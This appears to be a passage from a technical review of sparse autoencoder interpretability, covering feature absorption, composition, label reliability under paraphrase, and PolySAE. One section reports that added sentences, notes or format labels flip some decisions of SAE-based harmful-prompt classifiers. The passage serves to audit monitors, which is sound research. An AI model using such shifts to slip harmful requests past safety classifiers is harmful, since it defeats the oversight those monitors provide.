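A small example shows why training produces this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "sun" gives the activation $s$, and "short" gives $s + w$. Suppose that 20% of inputs are words other than "short" that start with S, 5% are "short", and the rest don't start with S.

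The SAE has one latent for each concept. Following the proof by Chanin and colleagues, let $\delta$ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full:

$$e_1 = s - \delta w, \qquad e_2 = w, \qquad d_1 = s, \qquad d_2 = w + \delta s$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the encoder rows, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the decoder columns. On "short", latent 1 reads $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 reads 1. Their sum is $(1-\delta)s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$, so the reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$. The sparsity penalty, taken here as the average total activation, is not the same:

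| Absorption $\delta$ | Latent 1 on "sun" | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |

Full absorption cuts the penalty by a sixth with no loss of accuracy. In general, the reduction equals $\delta$ times the frequency of the specific concept, so it is larger for common words than for rare ones.

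In the proof, $d_2$ can grow longer as it takes in more of $s$. If its length were fixed at 1, latent 2 would have to fire at 1.41 under full absorption, but the penalty would still be smaller than for two latents firing at 1 each. TopK SAEs don't have this penalty, but they limit how many latents can fire at once, and absorption frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy TopK SAE.

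They also trained SAEs on four artificial concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only together with another, the general latent stopped firing on the pair. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction part of the training objective is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity part does not favour the latents that a person would find natural.

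Absorption can also be partial. In a version where the general concept varied in strength, its latent activated at 0.22 on the pair when the concept was at full strength, and at zero when the concept's strength fell to 0.75. In another version, the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, and the general latent activated at 0.67 on the pair. Absorption can therefore appear as mild weakening on one phrase and no activation on another.

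### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate in four steps:

1. Find the latents that together track a letter, since there may be one for capitals and another for lower case.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each other latent. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a clearly larger effect than the rest and its decoder column points at least slightly in the probe's direction.
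4. Divide the count by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it excludes words for which several latents jointly absorb the general feature or the general latent still fires weakly. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer.

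Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured absorption in 36 more SAEs on layer 12 of the same model, with a similar criterion that doesn't require removing latents. These are their results for TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents:

| Active latents per token | Absorption rate | Precision of a letter's main latent | Letters on which that latent usually fires |
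|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 8.9 |

Allowing more active latents nearly eliminates absorption, but the main latent then fires on too much. At 640 active latents, the latent for one letter fires on at least half of the words for almost nine letters. The absorption rate in ReLU SAEs, averaged over letters, never exceeded 7.8%, but the sparsest of them had no latent that properly tracked the letter, so there was no general latent to absorb.

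Zhang and colleagues also found that the absorbing latent is often not very specific. In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main S latent missed 682 test words. One other latent absorbed 306 of them, but it responded to the letters "st" anywhere in a word, including "estanding" and "RestController". Only 56% of the words that activated it began with S. Absorption can therefore involve two concepts that merely overlap, unlike in the two-latent example, where every "short" is also an S word.

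Some misses are not caused by absorption. The main B latents missed many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". Of 84 such misses where the probe was right, only one met the criterion for absorption. Zhang and colleagues attribute the others to the model itself, which represents the first letter of these words only weakly.

There is less evidence about meaning than about spelling, which is an unusual kind of concept. Bussmann and colleagues give one example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

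### Splitting, hedging and composed latents

Three other effects can also leave an SAE without a clean latent for "shovel":

| Effect | What the SAE learns | What happens to the label "shovel" |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | a shovel latent with gaps, and a "snow shovel" latent that fills one of them | fails on snow shovels |
| Splitting | separate latents for snow shovels, garden shovels and toy shovels | fits no single latent, but fits the group |
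| Hedging | a shovel latent mixed with some of "snow" | may also fit snow without shovels |
| Composition | a "yellow shovel" latent and a "red shovel" latent, with none for colours or shovels alone | fits no latent |

Splitting is often harmless. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l". A researcher who notices both can combine them into a good detector. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still looks complete to someone who checks only its strongest examples.

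Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and it happens when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose that half of all texts about shovels also mention snow, and the SAE has a latent for shovels but none for snow. If the shovel latent always fires at 1 and its decoder column contains an amount $a$ of the snow direction, the average squared error on these texts is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$$

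This is 0.5 for a pure shovel column and reaches its minimum of 0.25 at $a = 0.5$, so training mixes half of "snow" into the shovel latent. A larger SAE could avoid this mixing by giving snow its own latent, but larger SAEs also have more absorption, so changing the size alone is unlikely to fix both problems.

Composition has a similar explanation to absorption. A toy model might store two colours as opposite directions on a horizontal axis and two shapes as opposite directions on a vertical axis. Every input has one colour and one shape. A red triangle with both strengths equal to 1 is the point (1, 1). Representing it with separate latents for red and triangle takes a total activation of 2, while a single latent along the diagonal takes only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

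SAEs trained on data like this learn the diagonals even when colour and shape vary independently in strength, though the diagonals then reduce the penalty by less. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 with separate latents and about 0.94 with diagonal ones.

The labels are less accurate than these figures suggest. For example, the diagonal latents represent an input that is strongly red (1) and weakly triangular (0.2) as 0.85 of "red triangle" and 0.57 of "red circle", although the input contains no circle.

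It is debatable whether this counts as a mistake, because an SAE can only find structure that is present in the activations. When colour and shape always have equal strength, the data consist of four diagonal lines, with no evidence that the model's designer had colours and shapes in mind. In ordinary text, colours and shapes also occur separately, so an SAE should be more likely to learn them as separate latents.

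### No single correct set of latents

If an SAE's size and sparsity determine whether it learns one latent for "red triangle" or separate latents for "red" and "triangle", there may be no correct list of latents to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this in two ways.

Bussmann and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others could only replace latents in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly. They reported that when they doubled the size of an SAE, only about a third of the larger one's latents represented new concepts.

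Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. Many latents broke down into simpler ones. For example, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, or looking for another way to find the basic units.

This is compatible with the finding by Peng and colleagues that many latents recur in SAEs of different sizes, since an "Einstein" latent could appear in every large SAE and still be a combination. The decomposition suggests a risk for label transfer, because if the "Einstein" latent includes the "scientist" direction, the separate "scientist" latent is less likely to fire on sentences about Einstein.

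A model may even use two sets of units at once. Imagine one that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. Every animal is a fixed mixture of attributes. Some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read only size, which also applies to houses. The same activation $x$ then has two exact descriptions:

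$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\, f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j\, g_j$$

The $f_i$ are animal directions and the $g_j$ are attribute directions. Adding the two sums would double the activation, so a single list of features can't include both sets. An SAE would probably activate an "elephant" latent, because that takes one latent instead of dozens. Its labels would then leave out size, even for circuits that use only size.

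In such a model, the "elephant" reading would stay high after one odd modifier. If all 50 attributes matter equally, each makes up about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, of the elephant direction. Adding "tiny" at strength 1 would lower the elephant reading from 1 to 0.86. Seven such modifiers, each opposing a different attribute, would bring it close to zero. Some people would object that this model has no real concept of an elephant, since it can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes.

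### When one latent can carry a general label

Zhang and colleagues put these questions in terms of sets. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it covers and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A latent, or a group of latents that must all fire together, can then match a concept to three different standards:

- It detects the concept if it fires on every input the concept covers, whatever else it fires on. A latent that fires on all nouns detects "shovel".
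- It separates the concept if it also stays silent on everything else in the dataset.
- It approximates the concept if it meets the same standard, up to a small error, across the whole activation space, including regions where the dataset has no examples.

Label transfer is closest to approximation because it concerns phrases that were not among the examples used to create the label. A latent could separate shovels from everything else in one dataset and still fail on "toy shovel" if that dataset contained no toy shovels.

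Let $C$ be the activations for inputs that the label covers and $D$ the activations for all other inputs in the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate them exactly when:

$$\operatorname{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\operatorname{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

$\operatorname{Conv}$ is the convex hull, which includes all the space between the points of a set, and the bar adds the edge of that region. The condition means that a flat boundary can separate everything the label covers from everything else. Requiring several latents to fire together can separate a concept even from inputs that surround it, as long as none of those inputs lies inside the concept's hull. If the activation for "spade" were halfway between those for "shovel" and "snow shovel", no ReLU latent could fire on both shovels without also firing on the spade.

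First letters come close to meeting the condition for a single latent. A linear probe draws flat boundaries, as a latent does, and it identified 95.8% of first letters correctly on the layer that Zhang and colleagues studied. Fairly accurate letter latents are therefore possible, but the SAEs mostly didn't learn them. The theorem shows only whether a suitable latent could exist, and the sparsity penalty helps explain why training may not find it.

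Even general latents without large gaps often had slightly wrong labels. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most selective latent that still fired on at least 70% of the letter's words. That latent was a good match for the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so a better label would be something like "B near the start".

### Remedies and what they cost

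Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy. Because each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the larger ones, a general latent in a small dictionary can't rely on a specific latent that only the larger ones contain.

The two-latent example shows how much this helps. Put the "starts with S" latent alone in the small dictionary. On "short", the small dictionary now leaves a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$, so absorption has a cost. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, the part of the loss on "short" that depends on $\delta$ is:

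$$\delta^2 - \lambda\delta$$

The minimum is at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the general latent's activation on "short" is 0.95 instead of 0. This fits the toy experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, in which an ordinary SAE's general latent stopped firing whenever a specific one fired, while the Matryoshka version stayed active. The Matryoshka SAE protects against absorption only if the two latents enter at different dictionary sizes. If every nested dictionary contains both or neither, absorption lowers the training loss as much as it did before.

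The lower absorption that Bussmann and colleagues found on Gemma 2 2B came with somewhat longer training and, at 40 active latents per token, slightly worse reconstruction. Hedging may be a less obvious drawback. It should be worst in narrow dictionaries, and the smallest dictionaries are narrow by design, so a general latent might keep firing on "snow shovel" but also start responding to snow.

Bussmann and colleagues also found improvements on probing and concept-removal tasks, but this evidence for the design is harder to judge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On two standard concept-removal tests, an SAE's scores could fall as it trained longer. The audit did not cover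 the absorption measure, so its results don't affect the main claim for Matryoshka SAEs.

A stricter remedy builds the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE to each general latent and runs it only when that latent is active. For example, the specific latents for divorce and engagement are under a general "marriage" latent and can fire only when it does. This design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE.

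It can't rule out absorption, because a latent in another branch can still fire in place of the general one, as the "st" latent did. It also allows each general latent only one active specific latent at a time, so "rusty shovel" and "yellow shovel" can't both fire under "shovel" for a rusty yellow shovel. A tree also gives every specific concept one parent, while "yellow shovel" belongs under both "yellow" and "shovel". Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in spelling, where the best latent for words beginning with "tw" was the one for W.

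Two methods keep the usual SAE structure and change the training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the word co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption, and reports less absorption on two models. *C2R* (2026) trains the SAE to choose latents consistently across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

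### Which modified phrases absorption should affect

Under absorption, a general latent should fail to fire on a specific phrase when another latent already covers that phrase. The training benefit of absorption grows with how often the two concepts occur together, so common phrases are most at risk. A "shovel" latent is more likely to miss "snow shovel" than "yellow shovel", because an SAE is more likely to learn a latent for snow shovels.

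Interference should show the opposite pattern and be worst for concepts that rarely occurred together in training. A test with equal numbers of common and unusual phrases could therefore help distinguish absorption from interference. If absorption is responsible, failures should also become more frequent in wider SAEs and less frequent when more latents can be active.

This makes absorption a doubtful explanation for most of the latents that stop firing on unusual phrases. It can't be ruled out, though, because the latent that replaces them doesn't have to match the whole phrase. A latent for beach toys might fire instead on "yellow shovel" if toy shovels are common enough in the training text.

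Researchers can check in individual cases whether another latent has replaced the silent one. If so, that latent should be active on the modified phrase, its decoder column should contain part of the shovel direction, and removing it should make the model behave less as if a shovel were present. If the original latent went silent only because the noun moved one place to the right, there should be no replacement.

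The same check matters when a label appears to work. Suppose a "gun" latent fires on "gun" but not on "toy gun". This fits the application reading, because a toy gun is not a gun, but absorption could produce the same result. "Toy gun" is a common phrase and may well have its own latent. If that latent's decoder column contains the gun direction, the general latent may not fire because of absorption, and it could still fire on a less common phrase such as "cardboard gun".

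## The same meaning in different words or surroundings

A "shovel" latent that stops firing on "yellow shovel" might also have stopped if someone had reworded the sentence, added a comma or put a remark about the weather in front, so the adjective may not be the cause. None of these other changes affects whether there is a shovel. The rate at which latents stop firing after such neutral changes is therefore the baseline for judging a modifier's effect, much like the "blick" control in the matched-pair test.

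Whether a change is neutral depends on how we read the label. Replacing "shovel" with "digging tool" shouldn't affect a latent that tracks the object, but it should stop one that tracks the word from activating. Adding a comma shouldn't affect either latent.

### Feature sensitivity

A feature can be unreliable even on text very similar to its own examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call the relevant property feature sensitivity: the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They measure it in four steps:

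1. Run the model on 2 million tokens and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a draw that favours stronger activations.
2. Show the snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked but without any label. Ask it to write ten new snippets that keep what the examples share and vary only where they vary.
3. Run the new snippets through the original model and its SAE.
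4. Count the share that activates the feature.

For a watermelon feature, the examples included a $600 watermelon and an eating record, and the new snippets included a sorbet recipe. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new snippets that activate it, so it is 0.7 if seven of ten do.

Leaving the label out of the prompt used to generate new texts keeps a faulty label from being mistaken for an insensitive feature. If a feature fires only on watermelons but its label is "fruit", new texts based on the label might be about pears. The feature would then look insensitive, when in fact the label is too broad. Tian and colleagues found in early trials that adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

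In a test of an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, most latents did well, but some with high label scores did not. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The labels of about 6% of these high-scoring latents would therefore often mislead a reader even before anyone added a modifier. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

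Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor texts. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with the relevant feature's examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. So most of the failures seem to be caused by the features, not the texts. A few may be caused by the texts, because some open with the key word and give the model little context before it.

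Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption, which is also more common in larger SAEs, may contribute to the drop.

These averages probably overstate how well the SAEs perform. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that had at least 15 examples and still fired on 90% of them after shortening. This excluded 51% of latents in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, including many that rarely fire or need a longer context.

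### More active latents, less stable ones

Paraphrase is a harder test, because it changes the wording around a concept while keeping the meaning of a particular text. In their rewording experiments, Huang and colleagues defined sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on its paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then varied the TopK limit $k$ and the size of the SAE separately on GPT-2. These are the averages for rare latents, which they define as latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs:

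| What they varied | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents allowed (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Total latents (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The total number of latents had little effect on sensitivity. As the budget grew, sensitivity fell steadily but reconstruction improved, so a researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest error would have chosen the one with the least stable rare latents.

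The likely reason is that latents near the cutoff have similar scores. Places go to latents in order of score, so those beyond the first 32 go to weaker latents. With $k = 128$, the scores of the last latent admitted and the first one excluded differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of texts, compared with about 10% at $k = 32$. For example, one latent ranked 128th, the last place available, on a sentence about the band BIGBANG as a musical entity "that transcends language". On a paraphrase, it fell to 155th and was excluded.

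Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs that had more active latents. The two results may be compatible because Tian and colleagues started mainly from each latent's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues counted every text on which a latent was active, however weakly. Allowing more active latents mostly adds weak activations, which would lower Huang and colleagues' measure without affecting Tian and colleagues' measure.

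Strongly active latents were also more likely to stay on under paraphrase in one JumpReLU SAE, which, unlike the earlier TopK SAE on GPT-2, does not fix the number of active latents. In this SAE, trained on Gemma 2 9B, paraphrases turned off 61.8% of the active latents closest to their thresholds, but only 1.5% of those furthest above them.

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by changing the training. Let $x'$ be the paraphrase, $a_i(x')$ the score of latent $i$ on it, and $B(x')$ a smoothed average score of the eight latents just below the cutoff. For latents that were active on the original, they added this penalty:

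$$L_{\text{rank}} = \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_i\big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. A latent therefore adds to the penalty unless it exceeds its nearest competitors by at least $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. On texts not used to choose these settings, sensitivity for rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. The method helped slightly on a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946) but not on Gemma 2 9B (0.647 to 0.639).

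That improvement may not make labels much more accurate. In a related check on GPT-2, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share active on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Much of the gain seems to come from latents firing more readily in general, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, so their figures may not apply to a latent's activation on a single word.

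### When the feature follows a cue word

Rewording can also show that a feature labelled with a meaning actually responds to a word that often accompanies that meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give the example of "wait", which language models often write when they abandon one line of reasoning for another. A feature that fires on "wait" could easily be labelled "backtracking", but it would miss "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and fire on "Please wait by the entrance".

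Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that researchers would pick out as reasoning features because they activate more on reasoning than on other text. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these latents. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not, and no latent passed all the tests.

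Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on sparsity. Suppose every reasoning text contains the cue "wait" at strength 1, plus other content of the same total length spread over 100 directions, each with a typical strength of about 0.1. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue's strength falls to 0.8, while the other content keeps only about 1% of its squared length. The SAE then represents the cue well but loses most of what distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another.

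This differs in mechanism from absorption, because no specific latent fires in place of the labelled one. It should matter less for "shovel", which people usually express with the same word, than for labels such as "deception" or "reasoning", which name things people can express in many ways.

Wang and colleagues tried to make SAEs less dependent on cue words by training them on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. With the cue words removed, these SAEs detected 66% of the backtracking, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. Averaging suits themes that run through a passage, but it is less promising for modified nouns because the average may not preserve which noun "yellow" described.

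### Shifts that recur

Mei and Ma's counts of lost latents showed that added text can silence latents even when the original wording stays intact. They also tested whether such changes recur, using the same 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs. Of their six kinds of change to a prompt, four altered its surroundings or presentation, and two were local edits. For each kind, they used five recipes, with up to three versions of each recipe.

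Their redistribution sensitivity score picks out latents that change a lot and in a consistent direction. If $a_f(x_0)$ is the activation of latent $f$ on the original prompt and $a_f(x_v)$ its activation on variant $v$, the average size of the change over all variants $V$ is:

$$h_f = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \big|a_f(x_v) - a_f(x_0)\big|$$

They take the 400 latents with the largest $h_f$ and keep those that respond to at least four of the five recipes, with at least 80% of the responses in the same direction. The set $S$ contains up to 20 of these, again chosen by size. The summary score is their average:

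$$\text{MeanRSS} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in S} h_f$$

Suppose there is one variant per recipe, and a latent changes by −2.0, −1.8, −2.2, −1.9 and +0.1. The changes average 1.6 in size, and the latent qualifies because four of the five are negative. A latent that changes by +3, −3, +2, −2 and +1 has a larger average, 2.2, but does not qualify because the direction of its changes is inconsistent.

To compare SAEs with different activation scales, Mei and Ma divided each SAE's six scores by their mean, so that 1 is the average change for that SAE:

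| Change to the prompt | Relative score |
|---|---|
| irrelevant sentence in front | 1.47 |
| distracting note in front | 1.34 |
| instruction about how to respond | 1.20 |
| format label such as "Prompt:" | 1.16 |
| extra punctuation | 0.53 |
| words swapped for others of the same type | 0.31 |

In all 27 SAEs, the first four changes, which added context or wrappers, caused larger shifts on average than the two local edits. The mean difference was 0.874, and the shifts from added context and wrappers were about three times as large. The word swaps caused the smallest shifts, even though they aren't strictly neutral, since one of them replaced "Maya" with "Olivia".

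The shifts also recurred on new variants. With their expected directions fixed, the chosen latents moved as expected 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random latents from the same pool of 400. When Mei and Ma left a whole recipe out of the selection and tested on it, the selected latents moved as expected 89.4% of the time.

Averaging over many sentences would largely cancel random noise from neutral changes, but it does not remove a consistent shift. The baseline therefore has to use a control that resembles the modifier in form.

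The score covers only latents chosen for their large shifts, so it doesn't describe a typical latent. Mei and Ma didn't check labels. Some of the latents may represent the added sentence or the prompt's format, and those should change.

### What the shifts do to a safety classifier

In the second half of the study, Mei and Ma asked whether these shifts affect decisions based on latents. They trained two linear classifiers to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, using SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze the classifiers and tested them on altered prompts. A linear classifier adds up the activations $\tilde a_f$ (rescaled so that latents are comparable), each multiplied by a weight $w_f$. The change in its score $z$ is therefore exactly the sum of the changes from each latent:

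$$z(x_v) - z(x_0) = \sum_f w_f\big(\tilde a_f(x_v) - \tilde a_f(x_0)\big)$$

The classifiers still distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones fairly well after the prompts were changed. Their AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, compared with 0.941 for Gemma and 0.919 for Llama on the original prompts. But the changes flipped between 4.2% and 9.5% of decisions, and the classifiers already missed 23.3% and 33.3% of harmful prompts in their original form.

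Larger shifts did not reliably cause more errors. In Llama, adding an irrelevant sentence moved the selected latents about twice as much as adding extra punctuation, but the two edits flipped similar shares of decisions, 7.5% and 7.1%. A large shift has little effect on the score if the latent has a small weight or if other latents cancel it out. A shift that does lower the score changes the decision only if the prompt's score was close enough to the threshold.

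Mei and Ma then tried to predict which prompts the classifier would misclassify in at least two of ten new variants. The original prompt's distance from the classifier's threshold predicted this with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Including the effects of about 20 selected latents raised these figures to 0.935 and 0.958. Restoring those latents to their original values inside the classifier reversed about 72% of its errors. The method is useful for auditing a classifier but not for detecting errors in live use, because the calculation requires knowing whether each prompt is really harmful.

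The classifiers gave weight to 415 latents in Gemma and 862 in Llama, so if one latent didn't activate, others could make up for it. A monitor that relies on a single latent labelled "harmful request" would probably be less stable, but the study didn't test one.

### Testing the labels themselves

Most of these experiments test features without comparing them with their labels. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compares the two, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the alphabet can change while the words stay the same. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary.

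Karne selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase of the same sentence, and whose public labels described content. Such a label implies that the latent should also fire on the other versions. The miss rate is the share of latent-sentence pairs in which it did not:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
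| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The two Serbian versions differ only in alphabet, so meaning can't explain the different results. Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms most common in training text, and Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four.

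The English figures are the closest thing available to a baseline for labels, but they could be too low for latents in general. The Russian paraphrase used for selection was a translation of the English one, so every latent in the test had already fired on a version of the same rewording. The figures could also be too high, because Karne recorded activations only at the last token. A latent might fire on "skier" in the middle of a sentence but not at the end. A related latent may also have fired instead.

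Karne also compared whole signatures. English sentences and their paraphrases had an average Jaccard overlap $J$ of 0.63. If both signatures contain the same number of latents, the share lost is:

$$L = \frac{1 - J}{1 + J}$$

An overlap of 0.63 therefore corresponds to a loss of about 23%. For Mei and Ma's overlaps, the formula gives losses within about three percentage points of those they counted. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study with 30 sets of sentences, found average overlaps of about 0.54 for paraphrases and 0.28 for unrelated sentences, or losses of roughly 30% and 56%.

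Bolik and colleagues found that a noun loses about half its latents in deep layers when one adjective is added. That loss is well above the estimates for paraphrase and close to the one for an unrelated sentence. But they measured at the noun in a four-word sentence, while Karne measured at the end of longer sentences, so the difference may be due more to the set-up than to the adjective. A direct comparison would test how paraphrasing and adding an adjective each affect the same labelled latents.

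## Compounds, negation and other meanings that are not sums

A paraphrase keeps a phrase's meaning, so the prediction from a label should stay the same. Other changes produce meanings that aren't the sum of their parts. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) gives the example of "dumbbell", which is not a "bell for dumbs" in the way that a bookstore is a store for books. In "not a cat" and "fake gun", the added word takes away from the noun's meaning, and the meaning of "a red square and a blue circle" depends on which color goes with which shape. An SAE reconstructs every activation as a sum, so its labels are most likely to fail on phrases like these.

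### What two latents can't represent

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "star" and one for "coffee", with decoder columns $d_s$ and $d_c$. When only these two are active, at strengths $z_s$ and $z_c$, the reconstruction is:

$$\hat{x} = b + z_s d_s + z_c d_c$$

This point lies in the plane that the two directions span, whatever their strengths. The word "Starbucks" and a passage about a film star drinking coffee could end up at the same point. If the model represents Starbucks partly with a direction outside the plane, such as one for brands, the SAE loses that part.

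Let "star" be (1, 0, 0), "coffee" (0, 1, 0) and "brand" (0, 0, 1). The film star with coffee is (1, 1, 0) and Starbucks is (1, 1, 1). With only two latents, the SAE reconstructs both as (1, 1, 0), so its squared error on Starbucks is 1.

An ordinary SAE can fix this by learning a latent for Starbucks. That latent could cover only the brand direction and fire alongside the "star" and "coffee" latents. But as with "red triangle", the sparsity penalty favours a single latent for the whole combination, so neither of those latents fires. This is absorption again. It is arguably correct for the "star" latent not to fire, because a coffee chain is not a star, but this is harder to justify for the "coffee" latent.

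### How PolySAE adds interactions

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, change the decoder so that a compound doesn't need its own latent. The encoder is the usual one. The decoder adds a term for every pair of latents and another for every three:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, p_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, t_{ijk}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is a direction for the pair $i, j$ and $t_{ijk}$ is a direction for three latents. Training sets the weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, and an ordinary SAE is the special case where both are zero. A pair's term is zero unless both of its latents fire. If the term for "star" and "coffee" adds the brand direction, the two latents together give (1, 1, 1), and the model no longer needs a separate latent for Starbucks.

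The obstacle is the number of pairs. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million, and in GPT-2 each pair would need a direction with 768 entries, or about 100 billion numbers in all. PolySAE avoids this with a low-rank trick:

1. It multiplies the latents' activations by a shared matrix to get a short list of numbers, typically 64, each of which is a mixture of all the latents.
2. It squares each number to get the pair terms and cubes it to get the triple terms.
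3. It maps the results back into the activation space.

Squaring a mixture produces the products automatically:

$$(u_s z_s + u_c z_c)^2 = u_s^2 z_s^2 + 2u_s u_c\, z_s z_c + u_c^2 z_c^2$$

The middle term is the interaction between "star" and "coffee". The method gives every pair a direction, but all of these directions are mixtures of the same 64 directions. On GPT-2 it adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

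A latent's contribution now depends on which other latents are active. If we ignore the squared terms and the triples, and fold the constants into $p_{sc}$, the "star" latent contributes:

$$z_s\,(d_s + z_c\, p_{sc})$$

The feature adds only the star direction when coffee is absent, but also adds the brand direction when coffee is present at strength 1. A label based on texts about film stars would describe what the feature adds without coffee, but not what it adds with coffee.

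This changes what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but not the rule for when it fires. The encoder still compares a reading along one direction with a threshold, so the "star" latent may not fire on "Starbucks". PolySAE also doesn't fully solve the original problem, because its reconstruction still depends only on the latents' activations. If the film star with coffee also activates both latents at 1, the pair term adds the brand direction there too, and (1, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1). The reconstructions differ only if the encoder activates the two latents at different strengths in the two cases or if another latent fires in one of them.

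### Do the interactions show composition?

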